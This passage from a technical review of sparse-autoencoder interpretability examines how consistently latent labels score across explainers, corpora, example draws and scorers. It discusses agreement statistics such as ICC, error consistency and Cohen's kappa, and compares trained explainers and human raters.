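| Draw of examples | 0.178 / 0.071 | −0.021 / −0.049 | −0.010 / −0.078 | 0.349 / 0.162 |

Except for fuzzing, a new explainer changes the scores more than a paraphrase does, but much less than a new corpus or a new draw. A new corpus or draw also changes the texts used to test the label, so the low ICCs in those rows don't show that the labels got better or worse.

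Three of the five labels for latent 2208 in Pythia, the algebra latent whose simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, are identical: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, and their purity scores were 0.40, 0.79 and 0.42. Someone who compared two explainers on different test texts could easily mistake a gap this large for a difference between the explainers.

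Another problem with the draw experiment is that the five draws differed by more than chance. Chance differences would cancel out over all the latents, leaving the draws with nearly equal average scores. Instead, the average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two unrelated models would hardly produce the same pattern by accident, so something about each numbered draw must have affected all the latents alike. One possible cause is a fixed random seed that picked examples of the same rank, in the same order, for every latent. Latent 2208 also follows the pattern, with its lowest score on the last draw.

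These shifts also make the published ICCs for draws hard to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues used a version of the ICC that assumes no such shifts, and Liljequist and colleagues show that it is misleading when they occur. The formula subtracts part of the shifts' variance from the stable differences between latents, which can push the result below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret their negative values as rankings less consistent than chance, but Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative value from this formula as a bad estimate. For simulation on Pythia, the published means and standard deviations imply an absolute agreement ICC of about 0.07 instead of −0.02. This agreement is still very poor, so the draw does matter, but some of its apparent effect may be an artefact.

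Scores can also differ between corpora for good reasons. If a latent responds to one thing in encyclopedia articles and another in source code, its label should fit one corpus better than the other. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor ICCs between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so differences in subject matter can't explain all of the instability.

### Is a new explainer worse than a paraphrase?

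The paraphrases are the best comparison for the explainers because Gemini Flash scored each original label and its three rewrites on the same texts. For simulation on Apertus, the ICC is 0.930 for paraphrases and 0.435 for explainers, which suggests that changing the explainer affects scores far more than rewording the label does.

But the scores in the paraphrase experiment were also much more spread out. Their standard deviation for simulation on Apertus was about 0.45, compared with 0.21 in the explainer experiment. As in the example with three latents, a wider spread raises the ICC even if each latent moves just as much. Multiplying the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}}$ gives the typical movement of a single latent's score:

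- For simulation, a new explainer moved the scores by about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus. Paraphrases moved them by 0.12 on both.
- For detection, a new explainer moved the scores by about 0.03 and 0.02, less than the 0.05 and 0.04 for paraphrases.

Measured this way, replacing the explainer changes scores little more than paraphrasing the label does, except perhaps on Apertus, where purity scores also changed more (by about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for paraphrasing). The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments seem to include different kinds of latents. Gemini's original labels were made in the same way in both, yet their detection scores on Pythia had a standard deviation of 0.058 in one experiment and 0.103 in the other. Latents with few activating texts have more variable scores, and more of them may have remained in the paraphrase experiment. Running both experiments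 on the same latents would show whether replacing the explainer has a larger effect than paraphrasing.

A smaller test comes closer to separating style from interpretation. Van der Ben and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, instead of Gemini, paraphrase Gemini's labels for the Pythia latents, so the labels had GPT-4o mini's wording but Gemini's reading of the examples. The ICC for purity was 0.459, about the same as the 0.480 with labels GPT-4o mini wrote from the examples itself. The change of wording could therefore account for all of the disagreement between the explainers on purity. For detection, the ICC was 0.868 with GPT-4o mini's paraphrases and 0.747 with its own labels. For simulation, the figures were 0.797 and 0.568. Those gaps may reflect differences in how the two models read the examples, although the difference in spread could explain part of them.

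### The explainer's share of the variance

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance in scores. They included the SAE's architecture, comparing three on each model, because researchers often use these scores to argue that one kind of SAE is easier to interpret than another. The table gives the shares in percent.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
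|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The explainer accounts for 5% to 11%, far less than the corpus in every row and far less than the draw in most. Its share is still larger than the architecture's in every row except detection on Apertus. Anyone comparing two papers that test different architectures with different explainers could therefore easily mistake an effect of the explainer for an advantage of the architecture.

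The percentages in each row add up to about 100 without the differences between latents, although the researchers' equation includes those differences in the total. A share of 5% therefore means 5% of the variance from these five sources, not 5% of all the variation in scores.

The equation also gives each explainer a single effect across all latents. The two explainers have nearly the same average, which would make this effect almost zero, so the published shares must also include changes in individual latents. The percentages in the text also differ from those in the table, with the draw's share of simulation on Pythia given as 59% in the text and 50% in the table. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate because they didn't run every combination of corpus, draw and explainer. The design can't show, for example, whether the two explainers would differ more on source code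 than on web text.

The explainer's share also depends on which explainers the researchers chose. They compared five draws and four corpora but only two explainers, both small commercial models of roughly similar ability. They deliberately chose a similar pair, expecting little difference, and they leave open whether the results apply to open-weight explainers. A much weaker or stronger second explainer could have produced a much larger share. The experiment also covers only one layer of each model, and latents in other layers may be harder to describe.

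### The scorer was also one of the explainers

Van der Ben and colleagues say in one part of the appendix that the scorer was a different model from the explainers, but in another that it was Gemini Flash, which wrote half of the labels. If the scorer was Gemini Flash, its own labels might have scored higher because it could interpret their phrasing more easily.

The averages show no clear sign of a bias in favour of Gemini's labels. GPT-4o mini's labels scored slightly higher on all four measures for Apertus and on simulation for Pythia, while Gemini's scored higher by less than 0.01 on the other three Pythia measures. But GPT-4o mini's labels might have been better by more than these scores show, with a bias towards Gemini's narrowing the gap. Scoring both sets again with a third model would be a better check.

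Replacing the scorer can change the results even when the labels stay the same. In *C²R*, the correlation between GPT-5-mini's and GPT-5's scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on how the SAE was trained. That is high enough for comparing average scores, but individual latents could still change rank. Both scorers come from the same company, so scorers from different companies might agree less.

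A scorer may give the same label different scores on different runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models grade the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. The ICC of the repeated grades was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, although only the randomness of the models' output had changed. Predicting a latent's activity is a different task, and Gemini Flash is probably more consistent at it. The paraphrase ICCs above 0.9 on Apertus include any noise from the scorer, so on Apertus that noise must be small relative to the differences between latents. However, Van der Ben and colleagues didn't score the same label twice on the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between the explainers is noise.

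### The missing measurement

Even a perfect ICC wouldn't show that two explainers wrote equivalent labels. The Apertus latent whose labels ranged from headings to assembly code got similar scores with every label, although each label was tested on texts from its own corpus.

The same thing can happen when both labels are scored on the same texts, because each can lead to correct predictions on different ones. Suppose the predictions from each label are correct for all ten inactive texts and three of the ten activating ones, for a detection score of 0.65. If the three activating texts are the same for both labels, the predictions agree on all twenty texts. If the two sets of three don't overlap, the predictions disagree on six of the ten activating texts, but the detection scores are still identical.

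Researchers who compare human and machine vision face the same problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that two systems can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different images. They measure whether the mistakes coincide, and call the result error consistency. If two systems have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong is

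$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed share of such cases:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Error consistency is 1 if two systems make exactly the same mistakes and 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks made very similar mistakes to each other. But the consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

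This measure would work well for labels. A scorer would predict the same texts once with each explainer's label, and kappa would show whether the two labels lead to the same mistakes. In the example where the labels recognise different texts, their predictions agree on four of the ten activating texts. Each label gives the correct prediction for three of the ten, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.4 − 0.58) / 0.42 = −0.43.

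Agreement needs to be calculated separately for the activating and inactive texts, because both labels reject the easy inactive texts, which inflates the combined figure. Over all twenty texts, the same two labels would have a kappa of 0.34, which misleadingly suggests fair agreement. A good test would also include near misses, such as texts that activate similar latents.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two equally accurate systems would have a kappa of 0.4 if one copied 40% of the other's outcomes and produced the rest independently. If their accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1, and if exactly one of them is always right, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini have similar average scores, so a difference in accuracy should limit their kappa less, although their accuracies may still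 differ on individual latents.

The main difficulty is sample size. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases. With 20 texts it would be roughly 0.9 wide, too wide to be informative about a single latent. An average over all latents would be much more precise, since 250 latents with ten activating texts each provide 2,500 pairs of predictions. Chance agreement would have to be calculated separately for each latent, because some latents are easy to predict with almost any label, and pooling them with hard ones would make the explainers seem to agree more than they do.

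Scoring one explainer's labels twice on the same texts would show how high kappa can get with this scorer, since only the scorer's randomness could lower it. If kappa were 0.8 between the two runs and 0.7 between the two explainers, the explainers' labels would be nearly interchangeable for this scorer. If kappa between the explainers were only 0.2, they would be describing different parts of what the latents respond to, even if their average scores were similar.

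Van der Ben and colleagues may already have most of the data. Their detection test produced a yes-or-no answer for every text with each explainer's label. If they kept those answers and used the same texts for both explainers, they could calculate kappa without calling a language model again. They would need new predictions only for the repeat run and the near misses.

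## Labels from stronger models, specially trained explainers and people

Explainers can differ in size, training or how they produce labels much more than Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini do, and some are people. Researchers who study such explainers nearly always score each one's labels instead of comparing the labels with each other, so most of the evidence on agreement is indirect.

### Larger models and people

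In July 2024, EleutherAI compared explainers of different sizes on a 132,000-latent SAE for GPT-2, a small early language model. The models labelled 350 latents, and one researcher, Gonçalo Paulo, labelled 35. Llama 3 70B then scored the labels by detection and fuzzing. Better models wrote higher-scoring labels. EleutherAI concluded that the models' labels were similar to the human ones, although 35 latents are too few for a close comparison. It also warned that people don't always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores when they write labels, so a label that people find good might need a different test.

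Paulo and colleagues later made the same comparison with 100 human-labelled latents. The table gives the median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Labels from Claude, Llama 70B and the human scored within 0.01 of each other on fuzzing and detection. The human labels scored higher on simulation, perhaps because a person more often names the exact word that activates the latent.

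The scores vary a lot from latent to latent, so a median from 100 latents is uncertain by about ±0.04, which is as large as the gap in detection scores between Llama 8B and Llama 70B. This comparison could therefore miss a noticeable difference in quality between the human labels and the models' labels.

Paulo and colleagues also tested the same three models as scorers, and Llama 8B has the same medians and quartiles for fuzzing and detection in both roles. Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce the same six numbers. One set of results may be a copy of the other, or both may come from a run in which Llama 8B was both explainer and scorer. If it did both jobs, some of its lower score as an explainer reflects a weaker scorer.

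Puri and colleagues compare model sizes more cleanly. They scored labels from six explainers on purity and on clarity, which tests whether a label is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes texts from the label, and clarity is $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability that one of these texts activates the latent more strongly than an ordinary text. Clarity is 0 if the two kinds of text can't be separated and 1 if they separate perfectly.

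| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement comes between 1B and 3B, and the smallest model often failed to follow the answer format. Beyond 8B the gains are modest, and improving the prompt can help as much. Going from 0 to 20 worked examples in the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as replacing Llama 70B with GPT-4o. A comparison of explainers therefore also depends on how well the prompt suits each one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have done better with a prompt written for it.

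### What a plateau can hide

Scores may stop rising with stronger explainers because their labels have converged on the same description, because the test contains no near misses, or because the scorer can't make use of a better label. Explainers with equal median scores can also disagree about individual latents, as Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini did.

Scorers miss fine distinctions. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly the same texts expressed a labelled concept. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, but on only 45% of those that GPT-4o rated as partial cases. This much noise could easily hide a small difference between two good labels.

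A harder test, generative accuracy, does separate strong explainers from weaker ones. A language model sees only the label and writes ten sentences that should activate the latent. The score is the share of sentences in which the activation exceeds half of the highest recorded value. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Neuronpedia labels for 300 latents from each of six SAEs. On average, the default labels by GPT-4o mini scored 27%, those by GPT-5 scored 41%, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%.

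This gap is much larger than the earlier plateau would suggest, although GPT-5 and Claude may also have had a different prompt or different examples. The two models were within three points of each other on five of the six SAEs and nine points apart on the other.

The default labels did better on a more lenient test. A label passes if the texts that a model writes to activate the latent do so more strongly, on average, than unrelated texts. GPT-4o mini's labels passed for 57% of latents. Evidently, many of them are roughly right but too imprecise to produce a strong activation.

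### SAGE: testing hypotheses in rounds

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the explainer run experiments, whereas an ordinary explainer reads its examples once and gets no feedback on its label. GPT-5 reads the ten strongest activating examples and writes four hypotheses about what the latent responds to. For each hypothesis it writes a test sentence, which SAGE runs through the model under study to measure the latent's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Once every hypothesis is settled or the rounds run out, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a label, which can describe several unrelated triggers.

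Han and colleagues compared SAGE with ordinary Neuronpedia labels on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels from the same examples, so only the method differed. SAGE had higher generative accuracy in all 12 layers, by 0.11 to 0.55, averaging 0.59 versus 0.30 for the ordinary labels. On predictive accuracy, a simulation score on new texts, SAGE did better in 11 layers and tied in one, averaging 0.71 versus 0.64.

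The figures for each layer are rough because they cover only ten latents, but a consistent lead across 12 layers is unlikely to be chance. The lead also means that the same explainer, given the same examples, can produce quite different labels depending on whether it can check its guesses. The difference in generative accuracy is about twice that between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 in He and colleagues' test.

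SAGE had an advantage on generative accuracy because it had already used test sentences and real activations to choose its label. The smaller gain in simulation is more independent evidence, since those texts came from a separate set with strong, medium and weak activations. SAGE also used many more tokens, about 26,500 per round, whereas EleutherAI's pipeline needed about 1,000 to write a label.

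### SAEExplainer: training on activations

SAEExplainer runs its experiments during training, so that the finished explainer can write a label in one step. It reads no activating examples. Instead, it receives the latent's decoder direction, the list of numbers that the latent adds to the model's activations when it fires. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the explainer's second layer the method changes that token's activations $h$ to

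$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the decoder direction and $\alpha$, the strength, is 1. The explainer is an instruction-following version of the model under study, so its activations have the right number of dimensions.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o mini's labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer then wrote six candidate labels for each new latent. Another language model wrote four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score was the latent's strongest activation on any of them. The researchers paired the best candidate with a plausible one that scored at least 15% lower, if there was one, and trained the explainer to prefer the best. They then repeated this step with the improved explainer.

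The table shows generative accuracy in percent.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini (default) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

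On every SAE, SAEExplainer beat the default labels by 10 to 27 points and the better of the two stronger explainers by about 3 to 9 points. These are averages over latents, so they don't show how often SAEExplainer gave a latent the better label. The size of the lead is also slightly unclear, because for layer 15 of Llama the main results put SAEExplainer 3.9 points ahead of GPT-5, while the significance test uses a lower score for GPT-5 and gives a lead of 5.9.

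The explainer's training reward was very similar to this test, which could exaggerate the improvement. He et al. used a different prompt to write the test sentences, but this only partly addresses the concern. Puri et al. had found a similar problem in an explainer for individual neurons, rather than SAE latents, that other researchers trained on labels with high simulation scores. Its labels kept their high simulation scores but often had low purity. Three people provided a stronger check by using the labels to pick the activating text from a pair. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 latents with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with the default ones. Guessing would give 25.

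The better explainers are also less likely to give similar labels to unrelated latents. He et al. took the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what share had labels among the 10% most similar. The share was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's, compared with 10% expected if labels were assigned at random. Some of the disagreement between default labels and better ones may therefore arise because the default labels are vague, not because they interpret the latent differently.

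### The word "Hates"

A test can settle a disagreement between labels, as one latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates. GPT-5's label in the catalogue was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" SAEExplainer's label described film titles that include the word "Hates". Both labels fit examples such as "She Hates Paris", because "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

To test GPT-5's label, a language model wrote a sentence about an analyst who "checks" some figures, "signs" a report and "sends" it on. All three verbs fit the label, but the latent's activation was 0. To test SAEExplainer's label, the model wrote a sentence about someone listing three films with "Hates" in their titles. The activation was 12.44, more than four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records for this latent.

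The zero is strong evidence against GPT-5's label, because if the latent responded to this kind of verb in general, at least one of the three should have activated it. The evidence for the other label is less complete, because the sentence that activated the latent contained both the word and the film titles. Testing "My sister hates Mondays" would show whether the word is enough without a title, and testing a list of films without "Hates" would show whether titles matter at all. He and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5's labels fail in this way.

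### SAEVerbalizer: reading the direction alone

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also have a language model turn decoder directions into labels, but they train it only to imitate catalogue labels. Their best version uses Gemma 3 27B and adds the direction, with a strength of 0.2, to the last four tokens of the prompt at layer 16, the SAE's layer. They train only the later layers, on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that passed a quality filter.

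Meng and colleagues didn't test whether these labels beat the catalogue's. They measured how often another language model judged the two to agree, on latents that SAEVerbalizer hadn't seen in training:

- 52.3% for latents whose catalogue labels met the standard for training data
- 56.1% for latents that met a stricter standard
- 80.5% for latents that met the stricter standard and came from the start of the dictionary, which this SAE's training prioritises

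Before training, Gemma's answers agreed with the catalogue for less than 3% of latents in each group.

This agreement is useful because the two labels come from different evidence. The catalogue's explainer used activating examples, while SAEVerbalizer used none for that latent, so a misleading set of examples is unlikely to have caused the same mistake in both labels. The labels are still not fully independent, since SAEVerbalizer may have learned the catalogue's labelling patterns from its training labels.

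When the labels disagree, the catalogue label may be the wrong one. Before filtering, Meng and colleagues checked 200 random latents from another layer of the same model by hand. They found no coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, the catalogue label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. With a sample of 45, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36% to 66%, but even at 66%, about a third of the labels for latents with a recognisable pattern would be wrong. The 155 latents without a coherent pattern also limit how well any explainer could label latents from top examples alone.

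For explainers that take directions as input, matching the model under study may matter more than size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to explain its own latents outperformed a trained Llama 3.1 70B. It also scored higher than the reference labels, which the researchers attribute to errors in those labels.

### Too little detail or the wrong concept

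Some of these disagreements are about how much detail to include, and others are about what the latent responds to. One way to tell them apart is to compare the texts that each label covers. The labels differ in detail if one covers everything the other does and more, but they describe different concepts if each covers texts that the other excludes.

| Catalogue label | Alternative label | Evidence |
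|---|---|---|
| Contractions with "n't" | Only "can't" (SAGE) | "Won't" and "don't" gave no activation |
| Locks that coordinate threads in code | The same, but not the everyday word "lock" (SAGE) | A sentence about a door lock gave no activation |
| Web development or programming | The Dart programming language (SAEExplainer) | A text about Dart gave 135.5, a text about HTML gave 0 |
| Lasting, enduring or eternal states | "Forever" (SAEVerbalizer) | The top examples all peak on "forever", but nobody tested "eternal" |

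In each row, the alternative label covers a narrower set of texts than the catalogue label or includes a limit that the catalogue label omits. The "Hates" labels also differ in detail by this standard, although He and colleagues describe GPT-5's label as a false concept. Every "Hates" in a film title is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label is too broad.

Labels can also share wording but name different triggers, as two labels from different stages of SAEExplainer's training show. For a latent in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer first wrote "HTML tags and their attributes", then named the opening tag for a table footnote, and finally the tags for superscript text. The footnote and superscript labels share much of their wording, but neither covers the other's texts. All of the sentences written from the superscript label activated the latent strongly, and none of those written from the footnote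 label did. A measure of wording might therefore rate these two labels as closer than the two for "Hates", which name the same trigger.

Detail can still determine whether a label is useful. An early SAEExplainer label for a Llama latent described naval ships and their specifications, and had a generative accuracy of 0. Adding shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes raised the accuracy to 0.8, and specifying the Royal Navy, commissioning and cancelled ships raised it to 1.0. But longer labels don't guarantee the right detail. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), raising the word limit in the explainer's instructions from 15 to 60 increased the average label length from 23 words to 35, but accuracy on a strict ranking test rose only from 57.3% to 60.2% across 2,240 latents from 28 SAEs.

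Tests also differ in which mistakes lower a label's score. A label that is too broad scores worse on generative accuracy but seldom on detection, while one that is too narrow can score well on generative accuracy. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", every sentence written from the label "stop after don't" would activate it, so the label would get a perfect score despite missing "won't". This could bias explainers trained on activations towards narrow labels. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at identifying how the latent affects the model's output. They suggest that choosing the strongest activation narrows a label's meaning.

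Agreement rates also depend on whether differences in detail count as disagreement. Meng and colleagues' judge counts two labels as agreeing if one is a subset of the other, so "can't" and "n't" would probably count as agreement. Their figures therefore leave out many disagreements about detail. Even under this lenient rule, SAEVerbalizer and the catalogue disagreed on 44% of the latents from across the dictionary that met the stricter standard.

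To classify a disagreement reliably, a researcher could write texts that fit both labels, only the first, or only the second, then measure the latent's activation on each set. If both labels are incomplete, the latent will fire on texts from both single-label sets. If one label is too broad, the latent will fire on the texts that fit both labels but not on those that fit only the broader one. SAGE already runs similar experiments on its own hypotheses, and the same procedure could test hypotheses from two different explainers.

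## People rating latents and their labels

Researchers often ask people to rate a latent or its label directly, for example by judging whether the latent responds to one recognisable thing or whether the label describes it well. Two people can read the same examples and disagree, so one person's rating is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second person would agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

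Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 labels is good or bad, and give the same verdict on 90. Cohen's kappa, which also underlies error consistency, corrects this figure for chance matches and works with any set of categories. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of items that the two raters put in category $c$, and $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, then

$$p_e = \sum_c a_c b_c, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

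where $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 labels. If both call half of the labels good, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If both call 90 labels good and 10 bad, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A second opinion would be most useful on the bad labels, but in this second case the raters agree on only five of the ten that each calls bad.

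Kappa is also less stable when one category is rare. If the raters agreed on one more bad label, kappa would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82 in the first case, but from 0.44 to 0.52 in the second. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows the same effect in real data from people who coded texts for social-science research. In four sets of texts where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, was below 0.45.

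Many papers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The statisticians who proposed these bands in 1977 chose them by personal judgement. A review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies, because they depend so much on how common each category is.

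Ordinary kappa is too strict for ratings on a scale because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty and compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference gets a quarter of the maximum penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights.

The choice of weights can change weighted kappa a lot. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated the same exercises from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements matter more than others.

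### Two researchers and 40 latents

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports one of the few measurements of how well people agree about SAE latents. The paper's system describes a latent in three parts: the text that activates it, the words that become more likely when researchers artificially strengthen it, and the relation between the two. In the running example, a latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten" makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores the description of the relation from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

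To check these scores, two researchers with SAE experience assessed the same 40 latents without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. For each latent, they rated the plausibility of the described relation from 1 to 5 and classified it as equivalent (the input and output express the same concept), shift (they express different concepts, and the evidence supports a link between them) or break (the evidence doesn't establish a link).

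| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, five-point scale | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) |
| Plausibility, pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Type of relation | 70.0% | 0.576 |

The researchers agreed closely on plausibility, though their ratings differed by at least two points on three of the 40 latents, and kappa's quadratic weights penalize smaller differences only lightly. Liu and colleagues also chose the sample to include low, middle and high system scores. This spread tends to raise kappa, just as it raises an ICC, so two people rating a random sample would probably get a lower kappa.

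They agreed less on the type of relation, and the two published figures reveal something about why. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.700 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} \approx 0.29$$

This chance agreement is surprisingly low, because it would be at least a third if two raters used three categories in the same proportions. The researchers must therefore have used the categories in different proportions.

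With only 40 latents and 28 matches, few arrangements fit both figures. In all of them, one researcher used one category 19 or 20 times and the other used it only 7 or 8 times. At least 11 of the 12 disagreements were also between the same two categories, in the same direction. This is one arrangement that fits, with X, Y and Z standing for the three types in an unknown order:

| | Second researcher: X | Second researcher: Y | Second researcher: Z |
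|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher: X | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| First researcher: Y | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| First researcher: Z | 0 | 0 | 13 |

If the published figures are accurate, the two researchers disagreed because they drew the boundary between "equivalent" and "shift" in different places, not because they were careless. In Liu and colleagues' classification, a latent that is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" is equivalent, while one that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" is a shift. Someone else could reasonably call both equivalent.

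One of the paper's main results is that 70.7% of 215 latents have input and output meanings that aren't equivalent. If the disputed boundary is the one between "equivalent" and "shift", a different person sorting the latents could get a very different percentage.

The system's pass decisions matched the first researcher's on 38 of the 40 latents and the second's on 37. The researchers matched each other on 37, so the system agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. On the finer ratings, it agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 compared with 0.87. But 37 matches out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 97%, so differences this small could be chance.

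Both raters were specialists, so the results may not apply to other raters. People who work on SAEs have seen many latents and know the usual patterns, such as latents that respond to part of a word. They have probably also come to similar views on how vague a description can be and still be useful. Two newcomers might agree less, and a newcomer and a specialist less still. A high kappa between specialists shows that they apply a similar standard, but people outside the field may need a stricter one.

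The agreement figures also don't cover the description of the activating text, which is the part most like an ordinary label. The researchers rated how well that description fitted each latent, but Liu and colleagues published agreement only for the relation between input and output.

### One rater for each latent

Earlier studies had more raters but couldn't measure agreement. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Gated SAE, which separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strongly it is active. They tested whether its latents were easier for people to understand than those of a standard SAE. Raters saw latents in random order, mostly without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether each latent was interpretable and wrote an explanation if they had one.

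Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated SAE's latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of SAE were at least comparable.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used almost the same design on 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs had three architectures, including JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind then used for Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings of whether a latent was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds mainly to one thing. The three architectures received similar ratings.

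This is a sensible design for comparing SAEs. With a fixed number of ratings, it's better to cover many latents than to rate a few repeatedly. Every rater also judges every SAE, so a lenient rater raises all the SAEs' scores alike and barely affects the comparison.

However, when each latent has only one rater, nobody can tell how often two raters would agree. Suppose two people rate separate sets of latents, and each judges about half of them interpretable. The data would look the same whether the two would always agree or always disagree about the same latent. Ratings like these can show that one person is more lenient on average, but not whether two people would pick the same latents as interpretable.

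Having all five raters also judge the same 20 latents would have solved the problem. It would have added 100 ratings, about a quarter more work, and given 200 pairs of verdicts to compare.

### Three experts and five categories

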